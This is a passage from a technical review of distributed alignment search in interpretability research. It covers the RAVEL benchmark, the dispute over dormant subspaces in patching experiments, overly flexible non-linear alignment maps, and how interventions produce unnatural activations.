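The RAVEL benchmark tests whether a subspace holds one attribute without also holding others. Suppose the base prompt asks what Albert Einstein studied and the source prompt mentions Marie Curie. Copying the source's values into the base run in the field-of-study subspace should change the answer from physics to chemistry, but doing the same in the birth-year subspace should leave it at physics. RAVEL averages the success rates on these two kinds of test. A subspace that held everything about a person would pass the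 first kind and fail the second, so RAVEL can reveal some problems that a single IIA score misses.

On Llama 3 8B, HyperDAS scored 84.7 with a separate hypernetwork for each type of entity, such as cities or Nobel laureates. Multi-task DAS, a version of DAS that trains on both kinds of test, scored 76.0. HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation.

The hypernetwork could also score well without locating the attribute. It could detect which attribute is queried in the base prompt, then choose an effective place to intervene only when that attribute is the one being swapped. Sun and colleagues prevented this by leaving that part of the prompt out of the hypernetwork's input. They also penalised it for matching one source token with many base tokens, and required one-to-one pairs of source and base tokens in the final test.

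Some of the token positions HyperDAS selects are still hard to interpret. For cities with three-token names, it usually read the attribute from the last token of the source name but wrote it to the second-last token of the base name. If the model stored the attribute in one place, HyperDAS should be able to read and write it there. When Sun and colleagues encouraged it to treat the source and base prompts alike, its score fell to 76.9, about the same as for multi-task DAS. Much of the improvement therefore depended on reading and writing in different places, so the higher score is weak evidence that HyperDAS is better than multi-task DAS at finding where the model stores an attribute.

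### What an intermediate score can mean

An IIA of 0.75 could mean that the hypothesis is roughly right for every input, or exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to distinguish these cases. They keep only inputs the model answers correctly and test swaps between pairs of them in both directions. They then look for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs pass both swaps. Finally, they train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group, which helps check that the pattern isn't a coincidence.

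One of their tests used a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple conditions that are each true half the time. They first looked for the final answer, and DAS found a subspace in layer 7 with an IIA of about 0.78. The hypothesis worked well among inputs where A and B were not both true. The answer to these inputs depends only on C, which suggested that the subspace held C and not the full answer.

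The score fits this explanation. If the subspace held only C, a swap would fail when C was false in the source and exactly one of the two inputs had both A and B true. That condition holds for about 19% of random pairs, so the IIA would be about 0.81. Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the algorithm as a separate variable, and DAS found it almost perfectly at another token.

They also tested the hypothesis that Gemma-2 2B recalls an item from a list by its position, but patched whole activation vectors instead of using DAS. With ten groups of items, the hypothesis held mainly for the first three groups and the last one. A classifier trained on sparse autoencoder features could pick out new inputs on which IIA was 98%.

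Their results on RAVEL are less convincing. A subspace that multi-task DAS learned for the language of a city had an IIA of only 14.3% on unseen pairs. Li and colleagues found groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with an IIA of about 98%. But when two cities share a language, swapping the language should change nothing under the algorithm, so a subspace with no effect on the output would also pass that test.

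Pîslar and colleagues handled their intermediate scores differently, by combining several algorithms and choosing one for each input. They might assign some inputs to the algorithm that stores X + Y, for instance, and others to the one that stores Y + Z. They could also assign an input to an algorithm with no intermediate variables, which is always right but explains nothing. They found that explaining more of the inputs lowered the IIA.

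### What DAS requires

DAS needs a hypothesis specific enough to predict what a swap will do. "The model represents months" is too vague. A usable hypothesis might be that the model stores the starting month and then adds the number of months. If the base asks for five months after June and the source starts from December, swapping in the source's starting month should change the answer from November to May. Testing rival algorithms that solve the same task, as Wu and colleagues did, also helps because comparing them is more informative than a single score.

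The training data must include pairs for which the hypothesis predicts a change. It should also include pairs for which it predicts no change, so that DAS can't succeed by transferring everything about the source. The model needs to be reasonably good at the task, or it will be hard to tell whether a failure comes from the hypothesis or the model. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) deals with this by training only on examples that the model gets right. It learns one-dimensional subspaces in 100 training steps of four examples each, so DAS doesn't always need much data or computation.

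DAS chooses the subspace that works best on its training pairs, so the reported IIA should come from different pairs, ideally with new words and sentence structures. A researcher who also tries many layers, tokens and subspace sizes should choose among them using data kept separate from the final test data. Otherwise the best result may partly reflect luck.

The number of test pairs matters too. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a formula for how many independent pairs a test needs if the number is fixed in advance. Guaranteeing a margin of error of 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 pairs. With only 100, the guaranteed margin is about 14 points, so a difference between 0.80 and 0.85 would mean little.

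Asiaee also notes that IIA is an average over a particular set of inputs and swaps, so changing the inputs or the swaps changes the claim. A hypothesis might score well when the researcher swaps one variable at a time but badly when they swap several together. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly describes DAS as testing a hypothesis only under a specified family of interventions.

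A low IIA does not prove that the model lacks the variable. Training may have found a poor subspace, the variable may be at another site, or the model may store it in a form that no linear subspace captures. A high IIA on new data is much stronger evidence, but the swap could still work through a dormant direction, which hardly varies on real inputs but would change the output if something moved it, like the fourth number in the voting network.

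## The dispute over subspaces that work when patched but may be unused

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that DAS can find a direction that passes a patching test even though the model doesn't normally use it, which they called an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that included the developers of DAS, rejected that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They described such directions as an ordinary part of how networks represent information. The two groups' measurements largely agree, so the dispute is mostly about how to interpret them.

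### How an unused direction can pass

A causally disconnected direction has no effect on the output, whatever its value. A dormant direction has almost no effect when researchers swap its values between real inputs, but setting it to some value that those inputs don't produce would change the output. In the voting network, the two coordinates of the circle of months were disconnected, and the fourth number was dormant.

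Patching a disconnected or dormant direction alone doesn't change the output. The disconnected direction has no effect on the output, and the dormant one has nearly the same value in both runs, so patching it barely changes the activation. But patching along a mixture of the two can change the output. The size of the patch depends on how much the two activations differ along the mixed direction, and this difference comes from the disconnected part. The patch then moves the activation by that amount along the whole mixed direction, including its dormant part.

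Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network to show this. It takes a number x, has the hidden state (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 0h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Here h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries the input to the output.

Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), which differ by (4, 0, 4). Along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mixture of h₁ and h₂, they differ by 4/√2. Patching along this direction therefore adds (2, 2, 0) to the hidden state for the input of 1, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

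| Direction patched | Hidden state after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁, disconnected | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂, dormant | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The mixture and h₃ cannot be distinguished from the model's outputs alone. DAS trains on outputs, so its training objective does not favor either one.

If the patched direction is at an angle α to the disconnected part, the patch moves the dormant part by cos α × sin α times the difference between the two inputs. An equal mixture of the two parts (α = 45 degrees) works best because it makes this movement largest, at half the difference.

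### Why MLP layers are likely places for it

The hidden activation space of an MLP layer contains both disconnected dimensions and dimensions that affect the layer's output. Most are disconnected (at least 2,304 of 3,072 in GPT-2 small), and these make up the null space of the layer's output matrix. The rest make up its row space.

Suppose an early head writes a signal to the residual stream, a later head reads it, and an MLP layer in between plays no part. The MLP layer still reads the stream, so its hidden activations vary with the signal, including in the null space of its output matrix. Changing the activations along some direction in that matrix's row space would write the same signal to the stream, because the matrix can produce any vector in the stream. A direction that mixes the two could therefore seem to carry the signal when patched. Makelov and colleagues expect such a direction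 in most MLP layers between two communicating components.

### The evidence from indirect object identification

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal in GPT-2 small. They found one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the final token. Both sites come after the S-inhibition heads write the signal and before the name movers read it. But earlier work on the circuit had found that the layer 8 MLP contributed little to the task.

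They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, with the aim of making the model answer "John" instead of "Mary". To measure success, they used the fractional logit difference decrease:

fractional logit difference decrease = 1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before it)

At 0% the patch has no effect, and at 100% the two names are equally likely. Above 100% the wrong name is more likely, and a negative value means the patch increased the odds of the right name over the wrong one.

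They then used a row-space test to check whether a direction's effect depended on its disconnected part. This test removes the direction's null-space component and patches along what remains. For the MLP, the null space is exactly disconnected. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so there, in place of the row space, they used the 192 dimensions that the queries of the three main name movers read.

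| What they patched | Fractional logit difference decrease | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

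Patching the MLP direction rarely flipped the answer, but it reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. For a sentence with a normal logit difference of 3.5, that lowers the odds in favour of "Mary" from 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Removing the direction's null-space part, which cannot affect the MLP's output by itself, eliminated most of this effect. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the same test. Patching the whole MLP activation from the other sentence slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer.

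They ruled out several other explanations. The test sentences used a new template and new names, objects and places, so the effect did not come from overfitting to the training sentences. Subspaces with 100 dimensions behaved similarly, and patching the one in the MLP reduced the logit difference by 62%. But when they split its directions into null-space and row-space parts and patched the larger subspace containing both, the reduction fell to 17%, because the dormant part now received its own value from the source sentence.

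In the strongest control, Makelov and colleagues ran an MLP layer with random weights alongside the real one, patched a DAS direction in the random layer's hidden activations, and added the resulting change in its output to the real layer's output. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference more than patching the original MLP direction did. The random weights contained no learned information about names, so DAS can find an effective direction in a layer that has no role in the task.

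They also had independent evidence for the residual-stream direction. They used gradients to find the direction that most affects how the name movers divide their attention between the two names. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, while random directions would have a similarity near 0. Among the attention heads and MLP layers they tested, only the S-inhibition heads wrote different amounts along the DAS direction for the two name orders. The evidence that GPT-2 small uses this direction therefore comes from the components that write to it and read from it, as well as from the effect of patching it.

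### Factual recall and fact editing

Makelov and colleagues then tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They trained a DAS direction in the MLP layers for each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Patching these directions often made the model give the other fact's answer, but patching only the row-space part or the whole MLP activation rarely did.

These patches are closely related to ROME, a method for editing facts in a model that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. ROME changes an MLP layer's output matrix W to W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. This adds (b · u)a to the layer's output at a token with hidden activation u. Patching along a direction v, from activation u′ into u, instead adds ((u′ − u) · v)Wv. The edit and the patch have the same effect on the layer's output at that token if a = ((u′ − u) · v)Wv and b · u = 1.

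So every effective patch of this kind has a matching edit, even if the layer doesn't normally store the fact. Makelov and colleagues also found that in layers 20 to 35, changing activations along a single direction could closely imitate ROME's edits. Without the null-space part, these changes barely raised the probability of the new answer. This may explain why Peter Hase and colleagues found that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Using a dormant direction is not a flaw in ROME, because an edit is supposed to change the model, but a successful edit to a layer doesn't show that the layer stores the fact.

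### What the reply argued

Wu and colleagues pointed out that a network's activations depend on its inputs and earlier layers, and nothing forces them to avoid the null space of the next weight matrix. A direction that the model uses may therefore lie partly in that null space. Even h₃ in the tiny network does, since it is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights map to zero, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). The first part accounts for 80% of its squared length.

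They also objected to the evidence from IOI. The MLP direction had an IIA of only 4.2%, although GPT-2 small answered about 91.6% of the sentences correctly. In their view, DAS had failed to find the position signal in the MLP, so the result was not an example of an illusion. They repeated the experiment and got similar results, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

The fractional logit difference decrease can be large even when the model's behaviour hardly changes. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the wrong name has all the remaining probability in both cases, the decrease is about 50%.

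Wu and colleagues had a more serious objection to the factual recall experiment. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction could therefore succeed by making the model return the other prompt's answer, and it might not work for any other facts. Wu and colleagues consider this a poor use of DAS, which should be trained on many examples and tested on new ones.

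### Checking the calculation for the tiny network

Wu and colleagues also used the tiny network to argue that the row-space test rejects good directions. Patching from 5 into 1 along h₃ gave an output of 5, but patching along only the row-space part of h₃ gave 1.8, so the test would count h₃ as illusory.

But this result depends on the length of the vector. The row-space part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), has a length of about 0.45. The patching formula uses the vector twice, once to measure the difference between the inputs and once to move the activation, so the effect of patching is proportional to the square of the vector's length. Here it is 0.2 times the effect of a vector of length 1 in the same direction. Rescaling the vector to length 1 raises the change in output from 0.8 to 4, which makes the output 5.

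| Direction | Output from patching it | Output from its row-space part, not rescaled | Output from its row-space part at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Length 1 is the right choice because the test is meant to patch a subspace, and a subspace has no length. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger. Rescaling does increase the result of their formula from 3.2 to 8, but the formula assumes that the null-space and row-space parts add up to the original direction, and after rescaling they don't. Comparing the outputs directly gives a difference of zero.

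The corrected calculation doesn't give Makelov and colleagues much support either, because both directions pass the test. The tiny network has one output, so its row space is a single direction, and every direction with a component in the row space reduces to that one. The test therefore can't distinguish such directions in this network, but it can in GPT-2 small's MLP layers, where the row space has up to 768 dimensions.

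When its row-space part is rescaled to length 1, a direction can also pass the test even if much of it lies in the null space. One example is the direction along which the hidden activations for a pair of inputs differ. Its row-space part contains everything in that difference that affects the layer's output, so patching it changes the output exactly as much as patching the original direction. The simplest other explanation for the fall from 46.7% to 13.5% is that DAS found a direction that differs substantially from the one along which the activations normally vary.

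### Which arguments hold up

The tiny network is poor evidence that a direction is illusory, as Makelov and colleagues partly acknowledge. Its behaviour doesn't determine whether h₃ or the mixture of h₁ and h₂ is the real direction. In an appendix, they rotate the axes of the hidden layer so that the mixture becomes one of the new axes. That axis now carries the input to the output, while one of the other two is disconnected and the other is dormant. On these axes, h₃ is a mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions. Patching h₃ also produces a state, (1, 0, 5), that never occurs normally because its first and third numbers differ.

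They argue that real models are different because their components provide natural boundaries. A researcher could make the MLP direction look like the main route for the position signal only by rotating the MLP's hidden activations together with the residual stream. Attention heads and MLP layers seem to do different jobs, so mixing them would probably give a worse explanation. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes these components are the right units.

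The low IIA shows that the MLP direction is not a good account of where the model stores the position signal, and both groups accept this. But a low IIA alone doesn't show that a component is irrelevant. When Wu and colleagues trained DAS on each layer 8 attention head separately, IIA was about 0% for every head. Even heads 6 and 10, which are both S-inhibition heads, scored below 20% together. Several heads contribute to the signal, so changing one or two often doesn't change the answer. The fractional logit difference decrease is useful in such cases. The example with probabilities of 0.505 and 0.5025 has little relevance to IOI, because the model usually strongly prefers the right name at the start.

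The strongest evidence against the MLP direction is that patching the whole layer did not move the answer towards the wrong name, and that a layer with random weights produced the same kind of effect. The factual recall experiment is much weaker evidence, because it shows that DAS can find a misleading direction when researchers train and test it on one pair of facts, but not that it would do so with proper training and testing.

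One interpretation still disputed is that the MLP contains two directions that both carry the position signal but normally cancel each other. In the tiny network, patching the sum of h₁ and h₂ raises the output by 4, while patching their difference lowers it by 4. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases like this as interesting evidence of hidden causal structure. Makelov and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely to be common, especially since the effect also appears with random weights. The disagreement matters little for claims about what the model relies on when processing ordinary inputs, because the layer as a whole does not supply the position signal whether the MLP direction is dormant or always cancelled.

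### Later tests

Moving an activation along a dormant direction necessarily gives it a value that ordinary inputs don't produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) made this point in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, which studies the wider problem of unnatural activations. Christopher Potts co-wrote both this paper and the reply to Makelov and colleagues. The paper argues that whether such a change is harmful depends on the researcher's claim. A patch that uses a dormant route can still show what the model can do, even if it doesn't show how the model normally does it.

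Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how often DAS has an effect where patching the whole activation has none. They tested 78 tasks in six models with up to about a billion parameters, at 18,221 combinations of task, model, layer and part of the sentence. At 4,300 of these, or 24%, DAS changed the output but patching the whole activation had no significant effect in the same direction, even when they also patched one other part of the sentence. The median DAS effect was 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input, and nine in ten were below 43%.

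These results weaken the advice of Makelov and colleagues, who recommended using DAS in the residual stream because it is less prone to the problem there. Tanyel and Ayvaz worked entirely in the residual stream. At a single token, it holds everything earlier components have written at that position, but later heads can also read other positions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the later attention patterns fixed, 75% of the total DAS effect at the 4,300 sites disappeared, so much of the effect came from changing where later heads attended.

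A larger effect than patching the whole activation is not enough to identify an unused direction. The residual-stream direction for IOI also had a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% compared with 123.6%), yet there is independent evidence that the model uses it. In the tiny network, the mixture has the same effect as the whole hidden state. Tanyel and Ayvaz accept that their comparison measures only how much of an effect the network produces without a learned direction, and cannot settle whether the effect is an illusion.

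Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created test cases with known answers by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. These pathways respond only when an activation in a later layer exceeds the highest value seen on any test prompt, so they do not affect the models' normal answers. After a successful patch, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to check whether the patch had depended on them.

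One task asked the models to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with the right pronoun. When DAS trained on a model with pathways that visibly changed the activity of individual neurons, 81 to 100% of its successes on this task got more than half of their effect from the pathways. The pathways were strong by design, so this shows that DAS will use such a route if one is available, but not how common these routes are in ordinary models. In GPT-2 small, adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of successes that relied mainly on the pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

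Liu and Chen then looked for natural versions of these pathways in the unmodified models. They restricted each later neuron to its normal range when the model gives the same answer, then checked how much of the patch's effect remained. In GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, they also trained a version of DAS that could not use the genuine direction or the main directions of variation. About 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement depended on unusual neuron activity at the final token.

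The low figures for GPT-2 small and Pythia are compatible with the original IOI result, because Liu and Chen patched only the residual stream, while the disputed direction was in an MLP's hidden activations. Their check can also miss a pathway in which every neuron stays within its normal range but the combination of values is unusual.

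## Alignments that are too flexible and activations the model never produces

A high IIA can be misleading even without a dormant direction. The search may be flexible enough to match an algorithm to a network that doesn't follow it, and the swaps may put the network into states it never reaches on ordinary inputs.

### DAS on networks with random weights

Geiger and colleagues tested for overly flexible alignments when they introduced DAS. They took networks with random weights, which did no better than guessing on the hierarchical equality task, and trained a rotation to make swaps change the output as the algorithm predicted. The input always had 16 numbers, but they varied the size of the hidden layer. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

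They found this reassuring, because DAS could not create the behaviour from a small amount of random structure. But the result also means that DAS can have some success without any learned mechanism if it has enough directions to search. Choosing one direction means setting 15 numbers in a 16-dimensional layer and 4,095 in a 4,096-dimensional one. The rate for random guessing may therefore be too low a baseline for IIA in a large model, and running DAS on an untrained copy of the model gives a better one.

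### Maps that can match any algorithm

A rotation is one kind of alignment map, the function that carries activations into coordinates matched to the algorithm's variables. The definition of causal abstraction also allows maps that bend and stretch the space, as long as the researcher can reverse them after the swap. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

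1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost always meet the second condition, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, but this seems rare.

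The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. If we number every IOI sentence, the map gives the activation for sentence 17 the coordinates (17, 17). The first coordinate is meant to hold the position of the repeated name, but each coordinate identifies the whole sentence.

If we swap the first coordinate from sentence 42 into the run on sentence 17, we get (42, 17). No sentence has these coordinates, so we can choose which activation the inverse map sends them to. From the two numbers, we can work out what the algorithm would answer after this swap. If it would answer "John", we choose an unused activation that makes the network answer "John".

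There are always enough activations to do this for every swap. If one activation puts "John" clearly ahead, so does every activation close enough to it, because a small change in the activation changes the output only slightly. That region contains uncountably many activations, while there are only countably many possible swaps.

Every swap then gives the predicted answer, but only because the map already contains the answer. The later layers only convert the chosen activation into a name, so the swaps provide no evidence of how the network solves the task on its own.

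### Flexible maps in practice

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training could find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could, using reversible neural networks, whose inputs can be recovered exactly from their outputs. Adding layers or making them wider gives a more flexible map.

They first repeated the hierarchical equality experiment. When the alignment map was a rotation, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original work. When the map was a ten-layer reversible network, the algorithms that stored whether the pairs matched had a near-perfect IIA in every layer, so IIA could no longer be used to locate those comparisons in the model. On a model with random weights, the most flexible map reached an IIA above 80%.

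Flexible maps also made it harder to compare rival algorithms. One task asks whether "(A and B) or (B and C)" is true, where each letter stands for a match between two objects. One algorithm computes the two bracketed parts and joins them with "or". Another computes "A or C" and joins the result to B with "and". With rotations, the second algorithm had the higher IIA, and the first algorithm's IIA fell to about 50% in the later layers. With a flexible map, both had almost perfect IIA.

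Some alignments still failed. For hierarchical equality, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map when the algorithm stored the identity of the first object. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on 1,000 examples, its accuracy on the training data was over 99%, but with 1.28 million examples it was at most 55%. The map was probably too small to memorize that many examples.

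Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on IOI, using an algorithm that stores the position of the repeated name. They aligned this variable with half of the dimensions in the middle layer. Only the two larger models had learned the task, yet a flexible map gave near-perfect IIA on randomly initialized models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover the randomly initialized models, because they don't solve the task.

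In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA throughout the model's training, even before the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Rotations had near-perfect IIA only once the model was fully trained. In one of five further training runs of this model, even the flexible map failed to find an alignment, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to poor training of the map.

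They call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A map restricted to rotations may miss information that the model stores non-linearly, but without that restriction, a high IIA is almost meaningless. There is no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

### What a rotation assumes about geometry

A rotation only lets the test replace the part of an activation that lies in a linear subspace. The network's later layers must still compute the answer from the result, so the rotation cannot act as a lookup table. This makes the test harder to pass, but it also means the test assumes that each variable has its own linear subspace, separate from the others.

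Geiger and colleagues acknowledged that a rotation might not work perfectly for a variable stored on a curved surface. They suggested using reversible non-linear maps instead, but thought such maps would rarely be needed because so many of the connections in neural networks are linear.

A linear map is sometimes enough for a circle. The circle of months lies in a flat plane, so a rotation can isolate the plane and swap both of its coordinates together, which changes June to December. But suppose a model stores the month as an angle in that plane and its confidence in the month as the distance from the centre. Swapping the whole plane then changes both variables, and no single direction holds the month alone. Polar coordinates (angle and distance) separate the two, but converting to them requires a non-linear map.

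A researcher who has already found such a shape can specify the polar coordinates in advance and train only the rotation that locates the plane, instead of learning an arbitrary map. This leaves training little room to build the answers into the map, so a low IIA would be evidence against the geometry they proposed.

### Checking whether a map does too much

Testing on new data can reveal that an alignment map is acting as a lookup table. In the main IOI experiment, the test sentences were new, but their names could also appear in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with names that were not in the training sentences, the flexible map failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. On the trained model, it still scored perfectly, and a rotation had a reasonably high IIA. The near-perfect alignment with the random model therefore seems to have depended on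 names seen in training.

Passing this test still doesn't prove that the trained model follows the algorithm. Its activations may represent word order and names in a way that works for any sentence. A flexible map could use this information to compute the answer itself, even if the later layers don't.

Researchers can also try maps of increasing complexity. In the 410-million-parameter model, maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training, which suggests that the model was developing a representation that simpler maps could align. But this approach sets no obvious limit on how complex a map should be. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same problem with probes. A powerful probe can memorise labels instead of revealing what a model encodes, but researchers never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

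Comparing the trained network with an untrained one is most useful when the map does well on the untrained network, since this shows that the map is too flexible. If the map does badly there, its flexibility might still explain most of its success on the trained network, where the activations contain more useful information.

An IIA well above the model's own accuracy is another warning sign. Sutter and colleagues sometimes saw IIA exceed the model's accuracy even with rotations, and suggest that the rotation may partly have learned the task. Swaps can also raise IIA by correcting the model's occasional mistakes, as seems to have happened in Alpaca, but this explanation is less convincing when the gap is large.

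### How a swap can leave a circle

The lookup-table proof is built so that swaps create activations the network doesn't normally produce. Swaps with an ordinary rotation can also create such activations, especially when the representation is curved.

Suppose the months lie on a circle of radius 1, with January at (1, 0) and each later month 30 degrees further around. April is then at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0). The table shows what happens if we replace only the first coordinate of the base month with that of the source month.

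| Base | Source | Result | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| April (0, 1) | January (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| July (−1, 0) | April (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| March (0.5, 0.87) | May (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 0.87) | 1 |

The first result is outside the circle and the second is at its centre, where no month lies. The third happens to land on May. Of the 144 ordered pairs of months, only 40 give a point on the circle, including the 12 that pair a month with itself. So if DAS uses only one dimension for a circle, most of its swaps will produce unnatural activations.

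Grant and colleagues proved a general version of this. Swapping coordinates between activations in a set always produces another activation in the set only if the values each coordinate can take don't depend on the others. Among convex shapes, which have no holes or dents, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. With a ball, for example, some swaps land outside it.

Swapping both coordinates of the circle keeps the month on the circle, but the full activation can still be unnatural. Suppose a model also stores the temperature in a third coordinate, and its inputs always describe warm Julys and cold Januaries. Copying July's position on the circle into a run about January produces a cold July, a combination the later layers have never received.

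### Measuring the divergence

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common interventions move activations from natural ones. On Llama 3 8B, they tested adding the average difference between two groups of activations, and replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third intervention came from the Boundless DAS experiment on Alpaca. In all three cases, the altered activations diverged more from natural ones than two sets of natural activations did from each other.

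Their main measure was earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that one set of points must move to match another. If the natural values are 0 and 2 and the values after an intervention are 1 and 3, each point has to move by 1, so the earth mover's distance is 1. For DAS, the natural set contains activations with the variable values that the swaps were meant to produce.

This measure compares whole sets, so a few very unusual activations may have little effect on it. Grant and colleagues also measured the distance from each activation to its nearest natural one, and to a flat surface fitted to its nearest neighbours. For a circle, the distance to the nearest natural activation is more informative than the distance to the average, because the average of all the months is the centre of the circle, a full radius away from each of them.

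### When divergence matters

An unusual activation is harmless for many purposes if the later layers process it as they would a natural one. For example, the next layer may multiply the unusual part by zero. Or the model may use only the sign of a number, so a swap can produce a new combination of values without changing how the model uses them. But a change that cancels out in a layer's total output could still mislead a researcher who is studying the layer's individual weights.

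Divergence is more serious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues show this with a small network whose three hidden units output zero when their input is negative. The network adds their outputs and answers "A" if the total is above zero and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. To change B into A, the researcher adds the average difference between the classes.

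| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B1 after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| B2 after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

The intervention succeeds both times, but for B1 it works only through unit 3. That unit is inactive in all four natural activations, so the success for B1 is not evidence of how the network normally recognises A.

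Grant and colleagues suggest moving the changed activation to the closest point between the natural A activations. The answer then goes back to B, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused the effect. But that point is halfway between A1 and A2, and the network gives it a total of 0. A mixture of two natural activations can be unnatural, so this check can also reject a change for the wrong reason.

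A patch can also look safe in one context and cause an error in another. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and a number that represents the context. After the patch to B1, the network answers C once that number exceeds 0.75, instead of the 1.25 required without a patch. A researcher who tested only contexts below 0.75 would miss the error.

Grant and colleagues propose a way to check for harmful divergence. The researcher fits a flat surface to the natural activations nearest the changed one, finds the part of the change that lies outside that surface, and adds this part to many natural activations. If the output stays the same, the divergence is probably harmless. They warn that the check is only approximate, since no one can test every context.

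### Training swaps to stay close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce divergence during training with the counterfactual latent (CL) loss, which Satchel Grant had introduced earlier. Suppose the base prompt asks for five months after June, and the source prompt for two months after December. Swapping the starting month should produce an activation that represents December and five. The loss's target is therefore the average activation from natural prompts that ask for five months after December.

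The loss measures how far the swapped activation h_new is from this target, h_CL:

CL loss = ½‖h_new − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h_new, h_CL)

The first term penalises distance, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Training minimises the usual DAS loss plus ε times the CL loss, where ε sets the weight given to natural activations.

In the Boundless DAS experiment, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering IIA. However, the method requires natural examples with the right combination of values. Prices could take so many values that these examples were rare in the original dataset, so Grant and colleagues had to generate a matching prompt for each swap.

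They also tested a version that applies the loss only inside the subspaces matched to variables. They trained a small network to sort artificial activations, which had two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise, into ten classes. Training DAS with only the CL loss gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007 along the meaningful dimensions, compared with 0.032 for the usual loss. IIA on classes left out of training was almost the same, at 99.9% and 99.7%. The CL loss never uses the network's answers, so the high IIA it gives doesn't come simply from training the swaps to produce the right output.

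The CL loss had a clearer advantage when Grant and colleagues trained DAS on closely spaced classes and tested it on widely spaced ones, or the reverse. Across 30 training runs, IIA on the new classes was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in earth mover's distance. The distance explained 73% of the variation in IIA. But the runs used three versions of the loss, so other differences between those versions may account for part of the relationship.

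Averaging also causes a problem for curved shapes. If the algorithm's variable is the month, the target for July will be close to July's place on the circle. But if the variable is the season, the target for summer averages June, July and August, and lies about 9% of the radius inside the circle. With broader categories, the CL loss would pull activations further from the curve. A target on the curve would avoid this, but the researcher would need to know the curve first.

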